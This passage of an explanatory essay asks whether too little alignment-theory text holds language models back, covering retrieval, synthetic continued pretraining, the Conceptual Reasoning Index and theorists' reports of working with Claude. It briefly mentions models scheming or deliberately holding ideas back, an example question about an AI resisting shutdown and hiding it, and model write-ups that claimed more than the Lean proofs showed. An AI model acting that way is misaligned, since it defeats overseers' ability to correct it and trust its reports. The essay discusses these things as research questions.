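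With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. A typical system cuts the documents into passages beforehand and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then turns the question into a list of numbers too and picks the passages whose lists are closest to it.

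Giving a model the missing text works well for rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a simple word-matching search, the models no longer did worse on questions about rare things.

But a question about Dante's birthplace contains the word "Dante", which makes the right passage easy to find. Suppose a theorist asks whether a new proposal for trusting a successor is sound, and the fatal objection is in an old comment that discusses a different proposal in different words. A single search may well miss it. A model that can read what it finds and search again has a better chance, as with the table of signs for the letter to Marmont.

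### Putting a subfield in the context window

A long context window can make the search unnecessary, because a user can supply everything on a topic at once. Documents in the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* average about 8,400 tokens, so a million-token window holds about 119 of them. At the earlier estimate of 36 million tokens, all alignment theory would fill 36 such windows, but a single topic can fit in one. For logical induction, a user might supply the original paper and all the articles on alignment foundations that Kirchner and colleagues attributed to Garrabrant and Demski in 2022.

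| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| *Logical Induction*, over 120 pages at a guessed 800 tokens a page | 100,000 |
| 95 articles by Garrabrant and 94 by Demski, at 2,200 tokens each | 416,000 |
| Total | 516,000 |

The 2,200-token figure is the average length of a LessWrong post. If these articles were twice as long, the total would be about 930,000 tokens, which would still fit but leave little room for an answer. Many of the articles are about other topics, though, and the user could leave those out.

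### Rewriting a small corpus before training on it

Fine-tuning puts the text into the model's weights. The simplest way is to continue pretraining on the documents as they are. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this with 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, totalling 1.3 million tokens. They asked Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, 4,609 multiple-choice questions about these texts without showing them to it. It answered 39.5% correctly before the extra training and fewer afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the model's general English ability, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways for the model to learn it.

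One remedy is synthetic continued pretraining, in which another model first turns the small corpus into a much larger one. The method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in a document, then describe how pairs and triples of them are related in that document. For "Logical Induction", the list might include traders, prices and the deductive process, and one generated passage would explain how the deductive process limits what a trader can gain. EntiGraph turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million, 350 times as many.

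| Model | Correct without the texts | Correct with the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after training on the generated text | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

Training on the generated text gave Llama 80% of the improvement it got from retrieving the texts. Doing both worked slightly better than retrieval alone. So for this kind of question, a developer can make up most of the shortfall after pretraining.

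The table also shows that supplying the missing text can reveal that a model reads poorly. Retrieval found a passage from the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama still got about 40% of them wrong. GPT-4 got only 14% wrong, although it had the advantage of seeing the whole article. Llama's low score without the texts was therefore due to both missing knowledge and poor reading, and more text would have fixed only the missing knowledge.

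### Later results with rewritten text

Since 2024, researchers have closed more of the gap. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced EntiGraph's procedure with seven fixed instructions, such as explaining the text like a teacher, working out its implications or writing a discussion between two readers. They had a model with 7 billion weights rewrite 200 Wikipedia passages up to 3,200 times each, then trained the same model on the resulting text, about 120 million tokens. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.3% to 91.3%, almost equal to the 91.4% it scored when it could read the passages while answering. On the longer texts that Yang and colleagues used, though, the method reached only 57.0%, hardly better than EntiGraph.

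Variety seems to matter more than cleverness. Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding text that improves test scores. The reinforcement learning method did better with small amounts of text but stalled at 74.2%, apparently because the rewriting model had started producing nearly the same text every time.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, found that earlier methods performed worse than retrieval even with 700 million generated tokens. The researchers beat retrieval by training on equal parts rewritten documents and generated questions with explained answers. When they also focused each rewritten document on a particular question, a model with 8 billion weights beat retrieval by a relative 4.4% on the same long texts. Across three document collections and two models, the method beat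 retrieval in five of six cases.

In a side experiment, Han and colleagues found that questions and answers about medical documents made training on rewritten stories more effective, even though they contained nothing about the stories. They conclude that question-and-answer text partly teaches a general skill of recalling and using facts. If so, what looks like a shortage of text in a small field may partly be a shortage of practice in using it, and practice on other subjects can help.

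A large developer could afford to generate the extra text. Expanding 36 million tokens of alignment theory by a factor of 350 would give 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.04% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger V4 model. Larger models also need less rewriting. Han and colleagues estimate that a model with 14 billion weights needs about 100 times the original text to match retrieval, while one with 1.7 billion needs about 800 times.

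It is less clear that the results carry over to theory. Yang and colleagues introduce their method with the example of a new area of mathematics that exists only in a few textbooks, unlike linear algebra, which a model can learn from lecture notes, forum questions and computer code. Alignment theory has a similar problem, but they tested the method on stories and journalism. A model could answer every question about what happens in a story and still be unable to find the flaw in an argument. Tang and colleagues point out that they didn't test subjects with intensive numerical reasoning.

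### What rewriting can't add

Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why rewriting helps even though it adds no new facts. Suppose a corpus deals with V concepts and directly states how each concept relates to λ others on average. Training on the original text teaches only the stated relations. The rewriting model repeatedly picks two concepts, x and y, at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from x to y, it writes out the chain and the resulting relation between x and y, and the trained model memorises both. If there is no chain, it writes nothing.

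As rewriting continues, the trained model comes to know every relation that such a chain can supply. When V is large and λ is greater than 1, the share of all pairs that it ends up knowing is about

(1 − ρ)²

where ρ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). With λ = 2, ρ is about 0.20, so the share is about 63%. No amount of rewriting will supply the other 37%, because nothing in the corpus connects those concepts.

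Synthetic pretraining can make up for the rarity of alignment theory in the training data, but it does much less to supply theory that people have never written. The rewriting model can add a corollary that nobody has written down if it can prove the corollary, but it can't add a definition that nobody has thought of unless it is already good at finding definitions.

Rewriting may not supply the missing examples of reasoning either. Tang and colleagues instruct the rewriting model to stick strictly to the text so that it doesn't invent facts. If it writes a discussion between two readers of a forum post, neither is likely to raise the objection that a real commenter would have found. Dropping the instruction would allow new objections, but somebody would then have to sort the good ones from the bad.

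Generated reasoning helps in some subjects. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models pretrained entirely on synthetic text derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. Leaving the written reasoning out of that text lowered scores by up to 10 percentage points on tests of truthfulness and reasoning in particular fields. But a model that writes such reasoning for alignment theory can only demonstrate what it can already do, and its output doesn't record how a theorist worked.

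### Attempts in alignment

The volunteers at AI Safety Info who maintain the alignment research dataset have also worked on a chatbot that retrieves passages from it. According to 2024 comments on *LLMs for Alignment Research*, the chatbot draws on papers, the wiki Arbital and forum posts that seem relevant and have enough votes. It ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and its developers planned to switch to Claude 3. They expected people to use it mainly to learn what the field already knows, but offered to write a different prompt for brainstorming. Demski was keen to try that with Claude 3.

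A commenter had also heard of plans to fine-tune the chatbot on alignment articles. Nobody seems to have published a test of a fine-tuned version or measured whether the chatbot helps anyone do research. Good answers to newcomers' questions would show that retrieval supplies facts, which the experiments with Wikipedia had already made likely. To find out whether the chatbot helps with research, someone would have to give theorists the chatbot for some problems and an ordinary model for others, and have experts compare the results.

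The 2026 paper *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* comes closer to research, but it deals with experiments. A model receives a short proposal for an experimental alignment project and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, with Claude Opus 4.5 acting as the expert critic. The model learns from criticism rather than from more text, so its progress is weak evidence about the fourth premise.

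Demski's essay describes an accidental test of what a little extra training can do. Anthropic had trained Claude to know some basic facts about itself, including the use of Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. When Demski discussed alignment with Claude, it kept proposing Constitutional AI as the solution to whatever problem came up, sometimes with incoherent arguments. Claude had evidently connected the new information to a wide range of topics, but it had picked up enthusiasm for the method rather than an understanding of it. This is one user's impression of an old model, but a model fine-tuned on alignment posts could likewise start advocating their conclusions without getting better at judging them.

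The choice of posts would then matter a great deal. The volunteers warn anyone fine-tuning a model on their dataset that its LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk. Tice and colleagues also found that small models behave worse after being trained on text about badly behaved AIs, which is another reason to choose the posts carefully.

### Many unfamiliar ideas at once

The main objection to retrieval and long context windows is that giving a model the text may not be enough. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) held that language models lose focus over long chains of inference. One reader thought the problem was that models have trouble with many unfamiliar, interdependent ideas that aren't on the internet and appear only in the context window. A person is slower in the first few minutes but can become fluent in such a system over days or weeks. As evidence, the reader pointed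 out that models do very well in programming contests, where each problem is self-contained, but less well on large existing programs full of local conventions.

Alignment theory is much like those programs. To assess a claim about logical inductors, a model has to use the technical meanings of "trader", "plausible value" and "exploit", and the definition of "exploit" depends on the other two. Someone who has worked with these definitions for a month no longer has to look them up.

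The reader expected the difficulty to be permanent. Another reader replied that it should disappear once models can keep learning as they work. Either way, the objection supports the fourth premise only against remedies that use the context window. It doesn't apply to synthetic pretraining, which puts the ideas into the weights, where models handle them better.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from the context window. Experts wrote 500 sets of material that models could not have known, such as the laws of an invented country, the rules of a new game or altered mathematical definitions, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A model solved under 1% of the tasks without the material, and the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% with it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks that involved a new mathematical formalism, which are the closest to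 alignment theory.

The average input was only about 10,000 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in more than half of its failures and misapplied something in about 60% (many answers did both). Giving it more time to reason raised its score by only 2.5 percentage points.

But the grading was strict. Tasks had about 17 requirements on average, and an answer counted only if it met all of them. About a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting mistake. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about 25% of tasks with 17 requirements. So a model with these scores could have learned most of the material but regularly missed a detail. One mistake can invalidate a proof, but a theorist can still use an analysis that gets 16 of 17 points right.

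Newer models have done better on a related test. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness, with the full rulebook available. Each model plays ten times and can take notes, and its score is the better of its last two games. One game takes an experienced person two to four hours. In Epoch AI's early experiments, models hardly improved with practice. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored above the median human participant. Part of that jump came from a card that lets a player bypass much of the strategy, and Epoch AI has since banned the card. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives in one version of the test when it had ten games instead of two.

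Current models can therefore learn at least one complicated system that they saw little of in training, so the prediction that they never will looks too strong. But they learned it by playing a game, where they could see when a plan had failed, and a theorist's definitions give no such feedback. A longer context didn't always help, either. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher when software condensed its history at 250,000 tokens than when the history could fill most of the window, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 12 points lower with the condensed history. A user who supplies half a million tokens on logical induction may therefore get worse answers than one who supplies only the best fifth.

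### An experiment with relevant and irrelevant papers

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the missing text is what models need for alignment theory, but the test would be fairly simple. Researchers would give a model without web access the same theory tasks under three conditions: with no added text, with the relevant papers in its context window, and with irrelevant papers of the same length. Experts would score the answers without knowing which condition produced them.

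Irrelevant papers are necessary because a long context can harm performance whatever it contains. They should be as technical as the relevant ones, perhaps on operator algebras, but not help with the tasks. Probability theory would be a bad choice for tasks on logical induction. Someone who hasn't seen the tasks should choose the relevant papers, and the tasks should be new, so that only the recall questions have answers in the papers or the training data.

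Suppose the scores were as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Added text | Recalling results | Judging new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% |
| Relevant papers | 90% | 32% |
| Irrelevant papers | 38% | 24% |

The recall scores would show that the model had lacked facts and that anyone could supply them. The relevant papers raised the judgement score by only two points, but the irrelevant papers lowered it by six, so the content of the relevant papers added eight. Even so, a model that judges only a third of new arguments correctly when given the whole literature has some problem other than missing facts.

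To test whether the context window itself causes that problem, the researchers could also train a version of the model on rewritten forms of the same papers. If its judgement improved much more than that of the model with the papers in context, the reader of Ruthenis's post would be right that models need such ideas in their weights. If neither improved much, the problem would not be a lack of the existing text. The researchers could also give able students the same papers and a few weeks to study them, to see how much improvement to expect.

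The experiment can't show what ten times as much new theory would do, because it uses only what people have already written. But it avoids the thresholds that complicate pretraining experiments, since a model can use a paper in its context window however rare the paper was in its training data. It also costs far less than pretraining. Detecting a difference of eight points would take several hundred tasks. With 300 tasks, three conditions and 20 minutes for each answer, one expert would need 300 hours to grade the answers, and a second would have to grade the same ones to show whether experts agree on what makes a good answer.

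## How well models do alignment theory

The data-scarcity explanation assumes that models are weak at alignment theory. No public test seems to cover alignment theory alone. The closest is the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Redwood Research and Anthropic released in August 2026. It tests reasoning about questions that are conceptual in roughly Carlsmith's sense. There is no score for original research, so the only evidence is what theorists report about working with models.

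### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Cooper and colleagues combine three tests into a weighted average.

| Test | What the model does | Items that count | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments against a text | 1,461 arguments | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 567 constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answers multiple-choice questions about copies and predictors | 407 questions | 20% | About 100 |

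On each test, 0 is the score expected from random guessing and 100 is the maximum. Even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because human ratings are noisy and the judge would not reproduce the noise. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. It beat Claude Fable 5, which does better on many other benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra came out later, so the highest score is probably higher now.

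The best models have almost reached the ceiling on DTBench, so most of the remaining gap must come from LMCA and ACCoRD. If Opus 5 scored 95 on DTBench and between 60 and 90 on ACCoRD, its LMCA score would have to be between 61 and 71, roughly 70 to 85% of a perfect judge's score.

Whether that counts as weak depends on the comparison, and nobody has measured mathematics or programming on the same scale. People who work on the problem mostly assume that models are worse at conceptual reasoning than at those subjects. In November 2026, the pseudonymous williawa argued in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that developers should not work on improving conceptual reasoning, because models' relative weakness at it is much of what keeps present systems from scheming. People who want to improve it disagree about the danger, but they also assume that models are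 relatively weak at it.

### Rating arguments

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) contains 560 texts that take a position and 1,461 arguments, each against one of those texts. The topics include decision theory, philosophy and risks from advanced AI. A model reads a text and an argument against it, then rates the argument from 0 to 1. According to Epoch AI, the model's score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings.

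In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rate arguments rather than conclusions because people who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the quality of an argument. For example, two people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can agree that an objection to it is serious, or that it misses the point because the text has already dealt with it. The rubric has separate ratings for centrality, meaning how much of the position would collapse if the attacked claims were false, and strength, meaning how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes, so a critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends refutes a quarter of the position. The rubric also covers correctness, clarity, irrelevant content and whether the critique sticks to one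 issue.

One of their examples is an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts, which many philosophers think is impossible. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so somebody who thinks all morality is nonsense could accept it. A better critique is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. The experts scored this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

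Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. Its written assessment treated the critique's point as a well-known fallacy in attempts to derive morals from facts. More philosophy in the training data would hardly have helped, since the gap between "is" and "ought" is among the most discussed topics in philosophy. The model relied on the stock objection without checking whether it applied. One would expect this mistake from a model that lacked good examples of reasoning rather than facts.

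Letting models reason at length before answering didn't help much either in the 2025 tests. Cooper and colleagues measured how often a model ranks two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, giving more weight to mistakes when the experts' scores were further apart. If the experts gave one critique 0.9 and the other 0.2, reversing them counts as an error of 0.7 and calling them equal counts as an error of 0.35. Random guessing produces an average error of 0.173. Extended reasoning lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and neither change is larger than the noise. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy.

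### How far to trust the ratings

A model's correlation with experts is informative only if the experts agree with one another. On 209 critiques that both Oesterheld and Cooper had rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted average of the rubric's items. The ratings of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.208. Four to six people also rated about 50 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

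This is better agreement than one might expect in philosophy, but the raters come from a small circle, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. A model that reached 85 would have learned to judge arguments as Cooper and a few others do. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. That may not matter much for alignment theory, since the raters are the sort of people who work on it.

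A more practical worry is that a model could do well by guessing from the style who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version, the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, and critiques written by models were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that guessing the writer wouldn't be very difficult.

LMCA could also be used to test the data-scarcity explanation directly, but it hasn't been yet. Philosophy has a far larger literature than alignment theory, and the same people rated arguments about both with the same rubric. If models judged arguments about free will much better than arguments about deceptive AI, the small corpus would be an obvious possible cause. The 2025 paper gives only one score for all topics together, although the researchers had labelled items by topic. A comparison would have to allow for some topics being harder,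 perhaps by checking how well the human raters agreed on each.

LMCA's topics also affect how much it reveals about alignment theory. An early release, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, said that only a small minority of its items dealt with AI safety or decision theory, and that more would follow. Of the 442 texts in the 2025 version, 168 came from books and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. So a model's LMCA score may mostly reflect how well it judges arguments in ordinary philosophy.

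### Consistent beliefs

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent. In an invented example, one copy of the model gives the probability that an AI will resist being shut down within ten years, and another copy gives the probability that an AI will do this and also hide it. If the first answer is 30% and the second is 35%, they break a rule of probability, because an AI can't be more likely to do both things than to do the first. Asking separate copies prevents the model from adjusting the second answer to match the first.

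Models wrote nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, and a program checked them. Cooper and colleagues reviewed 567 of them by hand and count only those. The best models are still well below the ceiling, and Cooper and colleagues are very unsure when any model will reach it.

High scores on ACCoRD don't require good judgement. A model with no knowledge of AI could satisfy the constraint by answering 50% to both questions above. Low scores are more informative, because when a model's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong.

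The rule that the model breaks is in every probability textbook. Scarce data might still explain why a model contradicts itself more on unfamiliar subjects, because its estimates there are little better than guesses, and guesses vary. Testing the model with the same types of constraints about football or the weather could settle this. If it were as inconsistent about football as about AI, a shortage of alignment theory could not be the reason.

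### Copies, coins and predictors

DTBench is the part of the index closest to agent foundations. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper checked every answer independently. Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 questions correctly. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI.

Here is a similar, invented question. An agent and a perfect copy of it sit in separate rooms. Each must choose Left, Right or Coin, and whoever chooses Coin goes left or right on the flip of their own fair coin. Anyone who ends up on the left receives $40. If the two end up on different sides, each also receives $100. Which theory can rank Coin strictly above both other options: evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither?

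An evidential decision theorist expects the copy to choose the same option. If both choose Left, they end up on the same side and each receives $40. If both choose Right, they get nothing. If both choose Coin, each is on the left side half the time, which is worth $20 on average, and their coins differ half the time, which is worth another $50. Coin is therefore worth $70 and is the best choice.

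A causal decision theorist treats whatever the copy does as beyond the agent's influence. Let q be the probability that the copy ends up on the left. The three options are then worth

- Left: 40 + 100(1 − q) = 140 − 100q
- Right: 100q
- Coin: half of each, which is always 70

The average of two numbers is never greater than both, so Coin can't beat both of the other options, whatever q is. The answer is evidential decision theory only.

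To answer such a question, a model needs only the definitions of the two theories, which philosophers have stated many times, and some school algebra. Repeating a popular account of Newcomb's problem isn't enough. Models' near-perfect scores on DTBench are therefore good evidence that a model can reason correctly with a few ideas from a small literature, as long as the reasoning resembles mathematics. They also count against the view that a model needs a large literature on a subject before it can think about it at all.

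This success is weaker evidence against the view that the small corpus limits harder kinds of work. All the questions are multiple-choice, so a model never has to notice that flipping a coin might help. The index also leaves out DTBench's 130 questions on attitudes, which cover the part of decision theory that people argue about. Some of the success might also come from memorization. The LMCA paper cites a 2024 paper by Oesterheld and others that describes a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, and those questions or close variants may have been in the training data.

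None of the three tests requires a model to produce an argument, let alone a theory. LMCA could be extended to include this. Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new argument against a text. A second model then rates it, using the rubric and the existing arguments with their expert ratings. They find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add this method to the index. But models are still much worse than experts at rating arguments, so a clever objection that no expert had seen might get a low rating.

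### Abram Demski in 2024 and 2026

Demski has described working with models on the same kind of problem twice, two years apart. In 2024, he wrote in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that asking models about technical alignment work got him "just garbage". He meant work in mathematical philosophy, and mostly versions of Claude before Claude 3. GPT-4 seemed worse to him. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out problems until the code worked. But when Claude attempted structured reasoning about philosophy, it was usually wrong, and he had no comparable way to push it towards a right answer.

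Demski had no systematic experiments to go on, and he saw another possible reason for the contrast. Models help beginners more than experts, and he might have been a worse programmer than alignment researcher. If so, an expert programmer would have found the models' code as disappointing as Demski found their philosophy, and the gap that a shortage of text might explain would have been smaller.

By 2026 Demski's experience had changed. *What comes with cheap math?* describes two months of work with Anson Berns on trust between logical inductors, done mostly with Claude Opus 4.8. They used logical induction to model both human intellectual progress and how AI systems improve, and studied when humans in such a model can justifiably trust the AI. Demski translated existing results about when to defer to someone else's judgement into this setting, which gave him a criterion for trustworthiness.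 He and Berns then looked at which proposed designs meet it, with Berns concentrating on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

Demski writes that Opus 4.8 is past "some sort of tipping point" for him, because he can keep going and making progress. But he can't confidently say that the work went faster than it would have with pen and paper, since talking to a model draws his attention away from the mathematics and toward the intuitions.

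He had Claude verify everything in Lean, but he hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. He asked models about them instead, and several times this exposed a big gap between what a write-up claimed and what Lean had checked. He expects there are more. In an invented example, the write-up claims that a weaker reasoner always does better by deferring to a stronger one, but the theorem in Lean also assumes that the stronger reasoner is already accurate about the questions at hand. Lean accepts the proof, even though this assumption makes the theorem nearly trivial.

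Even a proof without such tricks has to pass three checks that Lean can't make. The formal statement has to match the English explanation, the explanation has to match what Demski had in mind, and what he had in mind has to be a decent description of reality. He checks all three by writing out each result himself, which takes weeks. He also warns that impressive mathematics is no longer a sign that somebody has thought hard about a problem. He concludes that human discernment is still a bottleneck.

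Claude was useful here even though there is very little text on trust between logical inductors, which suggests that a model can be of some use without a large literature. But Demski supplied the question, the criterion and the idea of importing that criterion from work on deference. Claude worked out consequences and wrote proofs, and the evidence from Lean and the October mathematics release suggests models would do well at such tasks. Demski also lists serious gaps between the theory and the world that would remain even if all the results hold up. For example, his agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the theory ignores self-fulfilling prophecies.

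It's also hard to say what made the difference between 2024 and 2026. Demski suggested connecting models to proof assistants in 2024, and by 2026 he was using a proof assistant. His model was also far stronger, and he ran it inside a tool that lets it run programs and correct its own errors. None of these changes involved a larger corpus of alignment theory. Together they gave him, at least for the proofs, the kind of correction that had made models useful for programming two years earlier.

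### Other theorists

The theorist who called models almost always useless for anything novel works with David Lorell, and the comment in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* gives the view of both. When they are working, Lorell tries to give a model a task at least once a day on average. Models find known facts for them and occasionally combine several into a proof that is conceptually simple but technically dense. When the two researchers ask for something new, the model produces words that sound relevant but make no sense together.

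Their view of models' programming changed more quickly. In a later comment, they wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to speed up their coding dramatically even before the release of Fable, although it had mediocre taste and they wouldn't leave it to write their research code unsupervised. For theory, they wrote, models were still mostly a search engine. When another reader asked whether Fable and Sol, a newer model from a different family, were any better, the reply was that this was not yet known and was being tested, though both were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well. The reader who asked had noticed no significant difference but admitted to having become lazy about testing.

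These reports are closer to Demski's than they seem. Carrying known results over to a new setting and proving the consequences is close to combining known facts, which Lorell and his colleague agree that models can sometimes do. Demski also doesn't say that a model gave him a new concept. He may have had a better model, and he was more willing to let it run for weeks before checking the results. Demski and the others still differ in how much they value the same kind of help.

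Experts can also change their standards. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As they came to recognise AI's formal competence, they narrowed what they regarded as genuinely philosophical thinking. If alignment theorists do the same, they might keep saying for years that models can't do the novel part while counting less and less work as novel. But perhaps the philosophers were right, and had to see competent imitations before they could say what was missing. We can't tell from a study of 16 people which explanation is correct.

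Someone who works for two months with a model that agrees readily and writes fluent proofs may overrate the results. Demski seems well aware of this risk. The fairest check would be for theorists who weren't involved to rate his results alongside work that people did without AI, not knowing which is which.

### Ability has grown faster than the corpus

Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues see no sign of flattening. Their measurements of ranking error on their 2025 dataset go back a little further. The table shows the errors for OpenAI's models, each accurate to within about 0.02.

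| Model | Date of version | Ranking error | Share of guessing's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.173 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | 0.158 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | January 2024 | 0.152 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 | 16% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 | 29% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 | 54% |

GPT-3.5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. In the single year between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the error fell by almost half.

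The literature grew far less. The annual review of technical AI safety found 65 theory papers for the year to November 2025, compared with the roughly 4,300 alignment theory documents estimated earlier. Even if the review missed nine out of ten papers, the corpus grew by only about 15% that year. Most of LMCA deals with other parts of philosophy, whose literature is centuries old and grows even more slowly in proportion. So if the amount of text set a fixed limit on how well models can judge arguments, they hadn't reached it in 2024 and don't seem to have since.

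The best reply is that the limit depends on the size of the model. The experiments on rare facts showed that a larger model learns more from the same rare text, and something similar seems to hold for skills. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes a study in which researchers mixed two artificial tasks, comparing numbers and a kind of remainder arithmetic, into the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models reliably learned the tasks when examples were rare. In small models, as with rare facts, later training on common text erased most of what each example had taught. Larger models had already mostly mastered the common text, so training on it erased less of what they had learned from the rare examples. On this account, models got better at alignment theory because they became able to learn from the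 few thousand documents already in their training text.

That may explain part of the improvement, but size can't explain all of it. Qwen3-4B, a July 2025 model with 4 billion weights, had a ranking error of 0.142, about the same as GPT-4o's. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's size, but it is almost certainly many times larger. A model as small as Qwen3-4B can't have retained much more of a rare literature than GPT-4o did, so it must have improved in some other way. It might have learned from text written by larger models, a common way to train small ones. The comparison would be more convincing at a higher level of ability, because both models were still much closer to guessing than to the experts.

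General progress seems to explain much of the improvement. According to Epoch AI, the best scores on its index of general capabilities have also risen linearly since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. In 2025, the models that were best at judging arguments were mostly the ones that were best at everything else. The two indices use different units, so they can't show whether alignment theory is catching up with other subjects or falling behind. But if a shortage of text were the main constraint on alignment theory, general progress should have helped less than it seems to have.

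Steady improvement doesn't show that more text would be useless. Models could be improving every year for other reasons, and might have improved much faster with ten times as much text to train on. Developers may also have got more out of the same text by repeating it or having models rewrite it.

Cooper and colleagues roughly estimate that scores on LMCA will begin to approach the ceiling around August 2027. If scores on its arguments about AI risk levelled off well before those on ordinary philosophy, and human raters agreed equally well on both, the small corpus would explain the remaining gap much better than it does now. If both kept rising together, there would be little gap in judging arguments left to explain. Defenders of the explanation would then have to argue that the small corpus limits models' ability to invent new concepts, which no test yet measures.

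## Too little text or too little feedback

Models produce few good new concepts, possibly because nobody can yet score them. Developers improve a model by scoring its work, so they make slow progress where good work is hard to recognise. If this feedback-scarcity explanation is right, models would stay weak at alignment theory even if people had written ten times as much of it.

### Three ways to judge research

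Carlsmith gives two reasons why automating a kind of work depends on being able to judge it. Developers can train a model directly on the judgments, or use them to see whether other changes, such as changes to the model's tools, improve the work. He divides research into three kinds according to what evaluators can base their judgments on.

Some research aims to improve a measurable result. For example, researchers trying to make a model better at predicting internet text can measure its error after every change. Parts of alignment research also work this way, such as reducing how often a model cheats on coding tasks.

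Work that Carlsmith calls normal science is harder to judge. A biologist has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, and can't settle either question with a single number. But further experiments can expose a wrong interpretation, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work. He puts most experimental alignment research in this category.

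In conceptual research, people never get to see the answer, and disagreements last much longer than in the sciences. Carlsmith expects evaluation to cause the most trouble here, though he isn't certain. In 2025 he already found the leading models better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates, and conceptual work has the advantage of not having to wait for laboratory experiments.

### When a model finds nothing missing

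The theorist John Wentworth raised a harder problem in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. Suppose someone shows a model a piece of theory and asks whether any key idea is missing. The person can usually check an idea the model names, but has no way to check a reply that nothing is missing. Wentworth had already run into this problem when models approved analyses of his that contained a basic confusion.

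In the history of logical induction, for example, Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities in 2013 that no program can approximate. If a model had read the proposal and raised this objection, a proof could have confirmed it. If the model had found no fault, its approval would have looked the same as approval of a sound proposal.

Rewarding a model for confirmed objections teaches it to make correct ones, but doesn't penalize it for the flaws it misses. To count those, the developer needs work whose flaws somebody has already found. A small field has few such cases, and the model may have read about them in training. The shortage of feedback is therefore partly due to the shortage of text, since a larger literature would contain more known mistakes.

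Carlsmith replied that other sciences share the problem. A developer can test a new network design that a model suggests, but can't tell whether the model overlooked a better one. He sees no reason why alignment should be much worse off, as long as models aren't deliberately holding ideas back, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem in other fields. Wentworth roughly agreed but was more pessimistic. He expects models to be poor at ordinary science as well if heavy training on checkable results doesn't make them good at conceptual thinking.

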